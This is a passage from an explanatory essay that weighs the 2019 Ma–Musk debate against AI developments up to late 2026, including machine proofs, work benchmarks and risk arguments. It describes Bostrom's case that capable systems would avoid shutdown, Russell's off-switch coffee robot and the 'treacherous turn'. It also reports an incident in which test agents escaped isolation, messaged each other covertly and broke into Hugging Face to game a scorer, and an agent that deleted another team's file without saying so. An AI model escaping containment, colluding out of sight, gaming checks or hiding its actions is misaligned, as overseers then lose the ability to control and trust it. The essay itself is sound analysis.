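We can only guess why he left the rest out. A state-backed conference was an awkward place to predict a world war, especially during a trade war, and he had been similarly reassuring in Tianjin and Wuxi. But in Zhengzhou he had warned of decades of pain, so he did not simply save his warnings for foreigners. Musk probably influenced him too. Ma had never believed that machines would revolt, and he naturally took the other side when debating a man who talked about the end of civilisation.

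### After the debate

Ma sent a video message to the same conference in July 2020. He returned to his theme of self-knowledge in a more sober tone, saying the pandemic had shown "how little we know about ourselves", according to Alizila's *Jack Ma Calls for Wisdom and Innovation at World AI Conference*. He cited an Alibaba program that could detect Covid-19 in a chest scan in 20 seconds, and warned that technological change would come sooner and faster than before.

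That autumn he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group (formerly Ant Financial), and he largely disappeared from public view. Ding dates his re-emergence to around 2023, when he occasionally visited Alibaba and posted on its internal forum. In February 2025 he attended a meeting of entrepreneurs with President Xi Jinping. That April he told Alibaba's staff that technology "isn't just about conquering the stars and the oceans", a remark that recalls his argument with Musk about Mars.

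Ma made his fullest recent remarks on AI on 3 March 2026, when he and the heads of Alibaba and Ant met teachers at Yungu, a private school in Hangzhou founded by Alibaba partners. In *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*, Chen (2026) reported him as saying that AI's impact on society exceeds all expectations and that no one is truly prepared. "This change will come very quickly", he said, and children needed help to adapt "starting now". The group also expected many occupations to disappear. Peng attributed this view to Ma himself in *Jack Ma makes rare appearance with Alibaba leadership to discuss AI*.

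These remarks are closer to what Ma said in 2017 than to what he said in the debate. He still placed his hope in the young, and he again said that AI has chips and people have hearts, according to Zhu's *Jack Ma Visits Hangzhou Yungu School to Discuss AI*, an article labelled as AI-generated. But he had told Musk that people were smart enough to cope, and now he said that nobody was ready. He does not repeat in any of the three accounts that people can't create anything smarter than themselves, or that machines could never control them. He may have changed his mind, or the subject may not have come up in a conversation about schools. He has also had good reason since 2020 to choose his words carefully. He still rarely appears in public. In June 2026, he planted rice with Alibaba executives at a retreat that *Hard work and endurance* (Shen, 2026) described as symbolic.

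Alibaba's current chief executive says machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). Ma has added to the qualities he says belong to people. In 2017 he mostly named wisdom, and by the time of the debate he had added love. In January 2026 he told a group of rural teachers that the real divide in the age of AI lay in curiosity, imagination and judgment. He called curiosity "the true source of computing power", in the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba Founder Jack Ma on AI and Children’s Education*. By 2026, curiosity was also the quality Musk most wanted to build into machines.

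## Can people build something smarter than themselves?

In Boreham and Ding's transcript, Ma says that "according to the science" humans can never create another animal smarter than humans, but he doesn't say which science. TechCentral, a South African news site that ran Bloomberg's edited extracts, has "another thing" instead of "another animal". Ma probably meant both, because he had said a few minutes earlier that man cannot even make a mosquito, and he asked Musk for "animals or things" as a counterexample.

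Musk said he very much disagreed. Early humans, he said, were just running around trying "to not get eaten", and "we are not the last step in evolution". This combined two arguments, one from human progress and one from evolution. Heating and farming show that people know far more than their ancestors did. But a child born 10,000 years ago would probably have coped well with school, so the progress came from accumulated knowledge rather than better brains. The argument from evolution is stronger, because evolution has no intelligence and still produced human intelligence from organisms that had none.

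Ma could have answered that nobody designed that result, that it took billions of years, and that his claim was about things people design. Musk's example would then not have refuted the claim, but Ma would still have had to explain why designers can't do what an undirected process did.

### The maker and the thing made

Ma's claim that people can't build something smarter than themselves seems to rest on the idea that makers can't put more into a thing than they have themselves. That idea is false as a general rule. A crane lifts more than its builders can, and Ma had just told the audience that computers remember better and calculate faster than people. He needed to explain why smartness differs from strength, speed and memory, but he never did.

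One explanation is that designers have to understand what they are building. A weak person can design a crane, but perhaps only a very smart person could design a smart machine, because the machine's good ideas would have to come from its designer. The English mathematician Ada Lovelace published the classic version of this argument in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

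Alan Turing replied to her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted that she was right to say this about the machine she knew, but didn't think it had to be true of every machine. He then took the objection to mean that machines can never surprise us, and said that they surprised him all the time, often because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He argued that people wrongly assume that whoever knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, but nobody has worked out whether White can force a win.

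Turing also suggested a way around Lovelace's premise. Programmers could write a simple program resembling a child's mind and then teach it, and the teacher would often have little idea of what was going on inside it. Nine years later Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported that this worked for checkers, and that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours of play to play better than the person who wrote its program.

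Samuel's result refutes the general principle. Ma could still claim that machines can't surpass their makers in some fuller kind of smartness than checkers requires, but he would have to define it.

People also need to understand what they are building less than it might seem. To make a neural network today, engineers write a learning procedure, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody chooses by hand. Lance Fortnow, who studies how much work computations need, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that we have "no real idea" why neural networks are as powerful as they are.

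Ma said it was impossible to create something smarter than humans, "especially when you have so many smart people". Perhaps he meant that no machine would be smarter than all of them together, which would be a better version of his claim. A program could outdo every individual expert and still fall short of a profession that has worked on a problem for decades. Musk's examples from board games don't address that version.

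### Chess, Go and checkers

Musk said people used to treat skill at chess as a sign of human intelligence, then changed the standard once machines became good at it. His facts were mostly right, though he overstated several.

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in May 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. The match was tied before the last game, so "crushed" overstates the result. Musk's claim that a phone could crush the world champion by 2019 is less of an exaggeration than it sounds. In 2009 a program running on a phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw, and chess programs became much stronger over the next ten years.

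Musk also had the score right in Go, the East Asian board game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Musk then said that AlphaZero had beaten AlphaGo 100–0, confusing two programs with similar names. DeepMind's paper *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives that score for AlphaGo Zero against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee. AlphaZero, a slightly later program that learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go, won about 60% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. The error doesn't weaken Musk's argument, which depends only on some machine having far surpassed the one that beat Lee.

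Musk was furthest off on checkers. He said it has a "complete solution", so that literally every version of the game is known. In *Checkers Is Solved* (2007), Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced a narrower result, which game theorists call a weak solution. They proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake from the starting position, and their program can always get at least that draw. They didn't have a strong solution, which would give the right move in every position that could arise. Their proof needed calculations for about 10¹⁴ of the 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, or one in five million. It also wasn't "very easy", since their computers had been working on it almost continuously since 1989.

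### Clever and smart

The list of games didn't change Ma's mind. He said computers may be clever, "but human beings are much smarter". Musk replied, "Yeah, definitely not." Ma explained that clever is academic and driven by knowledge, while smart is driven by experience. He added that people had invented the computer and that he had never seen a computer invent a human being. That is true, but people haven't invented a human being either, and inventing a machine doesn't make the inventor better at the machine's task.

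Deep Blue fits Ma's sense of "clever" quite well. Its builders worked with grandmasters to give it a library of openings and a list of things to value in a position, and it used that knowledge to examine around 200 million positions a second.

AlphaGo Zero would have to count as smart. It started with the rules of Go and no human games, and at first it played at random. Its neural network took in the board and estimated a probability for each possible move and who would win. Before every move, the program used these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations, which usually led to a better move than the network's first choice. After the game, training brought the network's move probabilities closer to the search results and its prediction of the winner closer to the actual outcome. The improved network then played the next games.

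After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero was strong enough to win the match 100–0. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences that people had developed over centuries, and it eventually favored some variations that nobody had known. All of its skill came from experience, which is how Ma defined smart. DeepMind had published this almost two years before the debate. Musk had just quoted the score, but he didn't mention how the program learned.

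Ma might reply that millions of games inside a data centre aren't what he meant by experience. Someone who has run a shop can use what they learned there to run a school, whereas AlphaGo Zero couldn't play checkers. It also took 4.9 million games to learn Go, which a person playing ten a day would need more than 1,300 years to finish. Ma could therefore have defined smartness as the ability to learn unfamiliar things from a little experience. That would have been a serious distinction that researchers can test, and in 2019 people were far ahead of AI on it.

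Ma compared computers to cars. He said that only stupid people would have tried to outrun a car a hundred years ago, and that it is just as stupid to play Go against a computer, because people designed Go to play with each other. That is sensible advice, but the comparison supports Musk's position, because everyone agrees that cars are faster than people. If computers are to thinking what cars are to running, then people have already made something that thinks better than they do. The comparison also supports Ma's view of machines as tools, since a car doesn't choose where to go, but a machine can be smarter than its owner even if the owner chooses what it does.

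Musk then asked Ma to name something that people do better than computers, "and then let's see if that happens". Ma answered that people would create more tools that were much cleverer than computers. This didn't name a human ability, and it seems to conflict with his claim that people can't make anything smarter than themselves, unless "clever" means something different from "smart". Several minutes later he named love, but he described it in a way that no test could confirm or refute.

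In 2019 Ma could have given many better answers, such as tidying a kitchen, writing a good novel or proving a hard theorem. But Musk's terms were unfair to him, because "Let's see" has no deadline and Musk could always have asked for more time.

### Degrees of freedom

After Ma gave no example, Musk explained why he expected machines to win at everything. He described AI's progress as solving things with more and more "degrees of freedom", starting with checkers, then chess and Go, and finally reality, which has the most.

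In mechanics, the degrees of freedom of a system are the independent ways in which it can vary. Musk used the term loosely, for something closer to the number of possible positions. The two are related because each extra point on a board multiplies the number of arrangements. A Go board has 361 points, each of which can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ (about 10¹⁷²) arrangements, and a little over 1% of them are legal.

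| Game | Places on the board | Possible contents of each | Legal positions (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 32 | 5 | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Chess | 64 | 13 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Go | 361 | 3 | 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ |

Musk's "many orders of magnitude" is an understatement if degrees of freedom are counted by positions. Chess has about 10²⁴ times as many positions as checkers, and Go has about 4 × 10¹²⁵ times as many as chess. If degrees of freedom are counted by places on the board instead, Go has fewer than six times as many as chess.

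The number of possible positions is a poor measure of a game's difficulty, even though the order in which machines mastered the games fits his account. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and Charles Bouton published a complete method for winning it in 1901. Anyone can add heaps until Nim has more positions than Go, and the method still works with pencil and paper. A huge number of positions rules out trying everything, but there may be a shortcut. Go remained hard for computers for so long largely because nobody could write down what makes a position good, whereas in chess counting the pieces gives a rough idea. AlphaGo's builders got past this by training a network to judge positions.

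Reality also differs from Go in more than size. Go has complete rules, so a program can practise against itself millions of times at no risk, and every game ends with a clear result. A program being trained to run a hospital has neither advantage. Musk leaves out this difference when he describes "stepping through orders of magnitude", and it may matter more than the number of positions.

Machines have since climbed somewhat higher on his ladder. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which players can't know which cards they will draw. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best AI models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty in six months. But the game has fixed rules, and each run ends in a win or a loss.

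### Musk's question in late 2026

Suppose that Ma had answered "proving hard theorems". The answer would have held up for about seven years.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a machine-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture of the computer scientist Leslie Valiant that had been open since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own machine-written proof later that day. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026), a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, covered them on 3 December as "dual proofs".

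The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad − bc* and the permanent is *ad + bc*. Larger tables follow the same pattern with many more terms. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, far too many to add up one by one. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that there is a fast method for the determinant. Nobody had found one for the permanent, and Valiant conjectured that none exists, at least among methods that only add and multiply.

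"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size *n*, such as *n*⁵. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the permanent needs at least about 2 to the power (log *n*)^(4/3) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent, and that OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since *n*⁵ equals 2 to the power 5 log *n*, and (log *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*, no fixed power of *n* is enough. The true number of steps could be far higher, because the best known method takes roughly 2ⁿ.

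Both proofs come with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Aaronson, a complexity theorist, says this certifies them well beyond what a journal would normally ask for. Neither proof uses geometric complexity theory, the research programme that mathematicians had built with the permanent and the determinant as its first target. Both rely partly on diagonalization, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book", so the machines were not working from wholly new ideas, though human mathematicians mostly aren't either.

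These proofs count against the stronger version of Ma's claim, which is about many smart people working together, because a whole field failed to solve the problem in nearly fifty years. They also rebut Lovelace's claim, because nobody could have ordered a machine to carry out a proof that nobody knew.

There were other results besides the VP ≠ VNP proofs. In October OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the results held up, theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted a method for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. It doesn't use randomness, and its running time is proportional to the size of the problem. Aaronson's wife,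 also a computer scientist, had spent about two years on that question. Khanna, Putterman and Song credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and did the checking and simplifying themselves.

Fortnow's first reservation is that the AI behind the October manuscripts solved fewer than 10% of its problems, though that would be an extremely good record for a human mathematician faced with major open problems. He also doubts that AI will settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. He compares using language models on it to having many cavemen work together to get to the moon. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, but the new technique doesn't apply to ordinary computation.

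A reader named Patrick objected in the comments that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematics in months, and that few people would bet against human mathematicians over hundreds of years. Aaronson thinks a proof could come at any time. Fortnow's own record also gives some reason for caution. In 2022 he called it a distant dream that an AI system might fill in and verify the details of one of his papers. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine machines finding the proofs themselves within five years. In any case, P versus NP wouldn't have helped Ma, because people haven't solved it either.

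Like Go, mathematics suits machines because results can be checked definitively, in this case with a proof checker. The sharper definition of smart, learning unfamiliar things from a little experience, needs a different test, such as ARC-AGI-3. It puts the player into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the player has to work out the goal and the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, though some of the credit for the perfect score belongs to the people who adapted the setup. Still, if Ma had given learning a new game as his answer in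 the spring of 2026, that answer would have held for about eight months.

Ordinary office work would have been a better example for Ma. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the marks and Astra 65%. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is close to what Ma seems to have meant by lacking wisdom, and it is a serious weakness when nobody checks the models' work.

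Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why the results of such tests can differ so much from benchmark results. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train their models to do well on them, and many benchmarks compare new models with old ones rather than with people. At Epoch, the models had to gather their own context and use tools, as the staff do.

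The result has limits as evidence for Ma. It comes from one organisation with demanding standards, whose staff were marking the work of systems that might replace them, and an earlier round had only 11 tasks. The standard is also all or nothing, so work can earn most of the marks and still fail. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. None of this changes the finding that in November 2026 a competent researcher was still better at the whole job than a machine that could prove theorems no researcher had proved. Mowshowitz borrows the term "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for this unevenness from Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work.

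The people at Epoch don't expect to keep their lead for long. The best average rose from 65% in the round published in October to 82% a month later, though part of the rise may come from differences between the rounds. Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, had earlier tried to hand over his own job to AI. It failed every task he gave it, but he predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade.

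## Would smarter machines be dangerous?

A machine that proves theorems no mathematician can prove might still do exactly what its owner asks. So Musk could have been right about everything he said on chess and Go and still have had no reason to worry. He needed a further argument to show that smarter machines would be dangerous, and he didn't give one in Shanghai.

Musk came closest to warning that smarter machines could be dangerous when he said "I hope they're nice", but in Boreham and Ding's transcript he then goes straight to Neuralink. He assumed a benign AI in his bandwidth argument, and later called population collapse the biggest problem of the next 20 years "assuming that AI is fine". The only bad behaviour he attributed to a future computer was that it would "get impatient".

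Brown recalled in *Elon Musk Warns Jack Ma About Super-Intelligent A.I* that Musk had told American state governors in 2017 that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". Pedro Domingos, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, had responded with the word "sigh".

Ma said machines could not control people, but he gave little argument for this beyond saying that people invented computers and that a computer "is just a toy". GeekWire took his remark about inventing the computer to imply that people could keep it under control. But people can lose control of something they created, even if it is less intelligent than they are. In the 1950s, scientists in Brazil crossed African and European honey bees in the hope of getting more honey. Some swarms escaped, and by 1990 their descendants had reached Texas.

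Calling computers tools was fair enough for most software in 2019, which did nothing until someone used it. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by its own actions. It is more like a building contractor, who makes most of the decisions about how to build the house the customer has chosen. A customer can lose control of a contractor who has no wish to rule anyone, and people can lose control of an AI agent in the same way.

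### From ability to danger

Others had already worked out the step missing from the Shanghai debate. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two claims that he later developed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be extremely intelligent in this sense and use all of its skill to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He thinks it would be easier to build a machine with a goal like that than one with human values.

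Bostrom argues that we can't count on very smart machines to discover what is right and then do it. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a system could be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan brilliantly, including by scheduling painful appointments for Tuesdays.

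Bostrom's other claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that systems with very different final goals would have reasons to take the same intermediate steps. Even a system with no malice or fear of death would have reason to avoid being switched off or given a different goal, because it would then achieve less of its present goal. It would also have reason to acquire money and computing power, which help with nearly any goal.

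A few weeks after the Shanghai debate, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the argument concisely in a public exchange with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist. The Next Web (2019) explained his example to a wider audience. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is a small probability *p* that someone will switch it off on the way, but the robot can disable that person first. If it leaves the person alone, it delivers the coffee with probability 1 − *p*. If it disables the person, it delivers the coffee for certain, so disabling the person is the better plan whenever *p* is above zero. In the exchange, which the French newsletter Parlons Futur reprinted, Russell stressed that the robot has "no desire for power" and "no built-in survival instinct".

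By the same arithmetic, if *p* is 1%, the robot will leave the person alone as long as the penalty for harming people is worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee. So the danger only arises if the builders left something out of the goal. Such an omission is easy to notice when the task is fetching coffee, but the more a system can do, the more its builders have to think of in advance. Musk could have argued that a very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from correcting it, and that it would be good at both.

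### Objections to the argument

In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate one another. This is a fair objection to films about robot uprisings, but it doesn't apply to Russell's robot, which has no such instinct.

LeCun made better objections in the exchange itself, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He argued that once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to stay switched on. He said people would have to be remarkably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add new terms to the goal whenever the machine behaved badly. He also thought that a second machine, designed only to stop the first, would win if it had similar computing power.

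Russell answered the point about stupidity using the example of LeCun's own employer, Facebook, which LeCun had said no longer maximised clicks. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because clicks were the wrong objective, and that a company full of clever people had still given that objective to a system connected to billions of users. The example also supports LeCun's argument, since Facebook noticed the problem and changed the objective.

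A later critique, *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, found the exchange confused because none of the participants recognised how much the answer depends on the task environment. In the coffee example, the result depends on there being an off switch and on the robot being able to reach the person who might use it. A chess program has no reason to interfere with its owner, however well it plays, because it can only move pieces. The argument therefore applies to systems that can gain access to other machines, run copies of themselves or get in people's way. Few systems could do such things in 2019, but developers now build AI agents to use computers freely, which makes the argument much more relevant.

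Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to build in any particular goal. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), the philosopher John Danaher likewise stresses the words "could be" in Bostrom's supposition that a superintelligence could be programmed with stable, overriding goals. The logical possibility is enough to refute Ma's "impossible", but it doesn't show that disaster is likely, especially since nobody writes a single final goal into today's AI systems. Training gives them a mixture of tendencies, which may be less dangerous than one all-consuming goal but is also harder to inspect.

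### Mistakes people can learn from

Ma's argument about human mistakes was better than his argument about toys and tools. He told Musk that mistakes are among "the best assets of human lives", that the feared disasters of AI are "the mistakes that human beings make", and that people will correct them. This argument doesn't depend on machines being weak or stupid. It is also closer to Russell's position than it sounds, because giving a machine the wrong goal is a human mistake.

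Trial and error has worked very well in some dangerous fields. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their aircraft and training in response. This was possible because any one crash leaves most people alive to learn from it, the failure is obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. Airlines can also ground the aircraft, which has no ability to resist.

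LeCun wanted to develop AI in a similar way. A commenter on *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* described him as someone who tinkers, fixes problems as they come up and then forms a theory, whereas Russell wants a theory he believes in before going ahead.

Learning from mistakes fails when the first serious error is permanent. Suppose each new generation of AI systems carries a 1% risk of an irreversible mistake. The chance of getting through 100 generations without one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. But if people learn enough from smaller mistakes to halve the risk with every generation, the total risk never exceeds 2%. Ma's optimism makes sense if small failures come first and their lessons still apply to bigger systems.

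Bostrom's work gives two reasons to doubt that people will be able to correct a dangerous system. Unlike a badly built bridge, a capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to stop anyone from changing it. It would also have a reason to behave well while it was weak, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book. Years of good behaviour would then make people more confident in the system when they should be growing less confident. Nobody has observed such a turn on a large scale, and by its nature it would be hard to detect early.

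At the start of 2026, people could probably still undo the worst that AI agents could do. In February and March, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's summary of the *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, running without permission, but could not have protected these from people actively trying to shut them down.

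### The break-in at Hugging Face

A few months later, people had a large mistake to learn from. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with its usual safeguards reduced. Without any person telling them to, the agents escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

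The investigators looked for motives in the reasoning that the agents wrote down. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they started looking for a general way to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, which seems to have mattered more to them than stealing answers. Many recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began quickly joined in anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

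Some of this fits Bostrom's predictions closely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began gaining access and collecting information because both would be useful to the group. Nobody had given them that goal, but pursuing it helped them achieve the goals they had.

Self-preservation fits Bostrom's predictions less well. Some agents deliberately risked ruining their own attempt at a task so that the others could learn something. Bostrom had partly allowed for this, since he expected software that can copy itself to care more about its goals than about any one copy. A simpler explanation is that many of these agents thought they had already failed.

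The incident was also quite different from the revolt of the machines that Ma dismissed. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, notes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to deceive a scoring program, but they misunderstood it and spent days trying to get around a check it did not make, so the effort did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

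Ma could have used OpenAI's account as a list of human mistakes. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. OpenAI already had software that checked its agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

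Still, the fact that people caused the incident doesn't make it harmless, and Ma treated "mistake" and "disaster" as alternatives. The Titanic was both.

### How often agents cheat

The agents in July were working on a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their behaviour is a poor guide to ordinary use. The security company Gray Swan launched a better guide, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a ranking of 20 models by the share of runs in which they cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

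The table combines figures from Gray Swan's own pages with those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
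| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Astra is one of the most capable models in the world and cheats the least, so greater ability evidently doesn't have to lead to more cheating. This is good evidence for Ma and LeCun, because it suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating if they try. It is awkward for Musk, whose company makes Grok and who now says that people who help build AI may be able to steer it.

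Even at a rate of 0.8%, a million tasks would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) has also warned that more capable models could do more harm even if they cheat no more often, because they may find methods that work better and are harder to detect. AISI used an AI model to look for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability, and it describes the resulting figures as lower bounds because that monitor misses some cases. InternetUA mentions an Anthropic study from August which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

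Cheating is also different from loss of control, although Gray Swan lists its test under loss of control. The agent that deleted the other team's file took a careless shortcut, and its owner could have stopped it at any time. The rates measure how often agents ignore what people meant, but not what an agent would do if it could also prevent people from intervening.

### Whether people corrected the mistake

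OpenAI's first attempt to fix the problem failed. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much this mattered. They closed one gap and rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. After Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July, the agents spent six more days working their way into OpenAI's own research computers before an alarm led staff to start shutting the tests down. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in about ten weeks after the first message on 12 May, and four days after Hugging Face had announced the intrusion.

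OpenAI's response after that was much more serious. It paused training for two weeks on models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also began rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023. It now trains agents to stop when a task is broken and requires monitoring of their reasoning in tests like the one in July. Staff are expected to halt any activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI stressed that the measures were part of a broader tightening and not simply a reaction to the break-in.

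Axios reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, published on 7 August, Stokel-Walker described a British evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online.

This partly supports Ma's trust in correction. The damage was limited, OpenAI could still switch the agents off, and it gave up time and money to make a repeat less likely. Astra's low cheating rate in November is also encouraging, though Gray Swan has no figure for the unreleased model that led the attack, so nobody can measure the improvement directly. But people had missed the early signs and then thought they had fixed the problem when they hadn't. They got another chance because these agents were trying to pass a test and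 had no plan for responding to a shutdown. More capable agents with a longer-term goal might not have given people another chance to correct them.

Learning also depends on who gets to see what went wrong. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the incident, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry were pressing for a fuller account. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards and planned remedies, and allowed OpenAI to remove non-public information. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report noted it.

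METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* went further and asked for access, required by law if necessary, like that of America's National Transportation Safety Board, whose investigators don't have to negotiate with the airline over which questions they may ask after a plane crash.

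## Work and falling birth rates

The argument about AI's danger may not be settled for decades, but Ma's and Musk's forecasts about work and births are easier to check because several included numbers.

Ma and Musk both expected people to have far less work to do, although Bloomberg wrote that falling birth rates were just about the only thing they agreed on. Neither man remarked on this shared expectation, and they differed mainly on whether to welcome it. Ma looked forward to the free time, while Musk said AI would make jobs "kind of pointless" and soon moved on to the danger of being left behind.

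### A week of twelve hours

Ma had praised the 996 week a few months earlier, to widespread anger, but in Shanghai he said that people should work "three days a week, four hours a day". In Boreham and Ding's transcript, he says people need not worry about jobs, because new technology has created plenty of them for 200 years and there will be enough. He says AI will also give people more free time, as electricity did when it let them go out to karaoke and dance parties in the evening. He adds that as people live to 120 and have fewer children, there will be jobs that nobody wants, such as looking after the old, and machines can do them.

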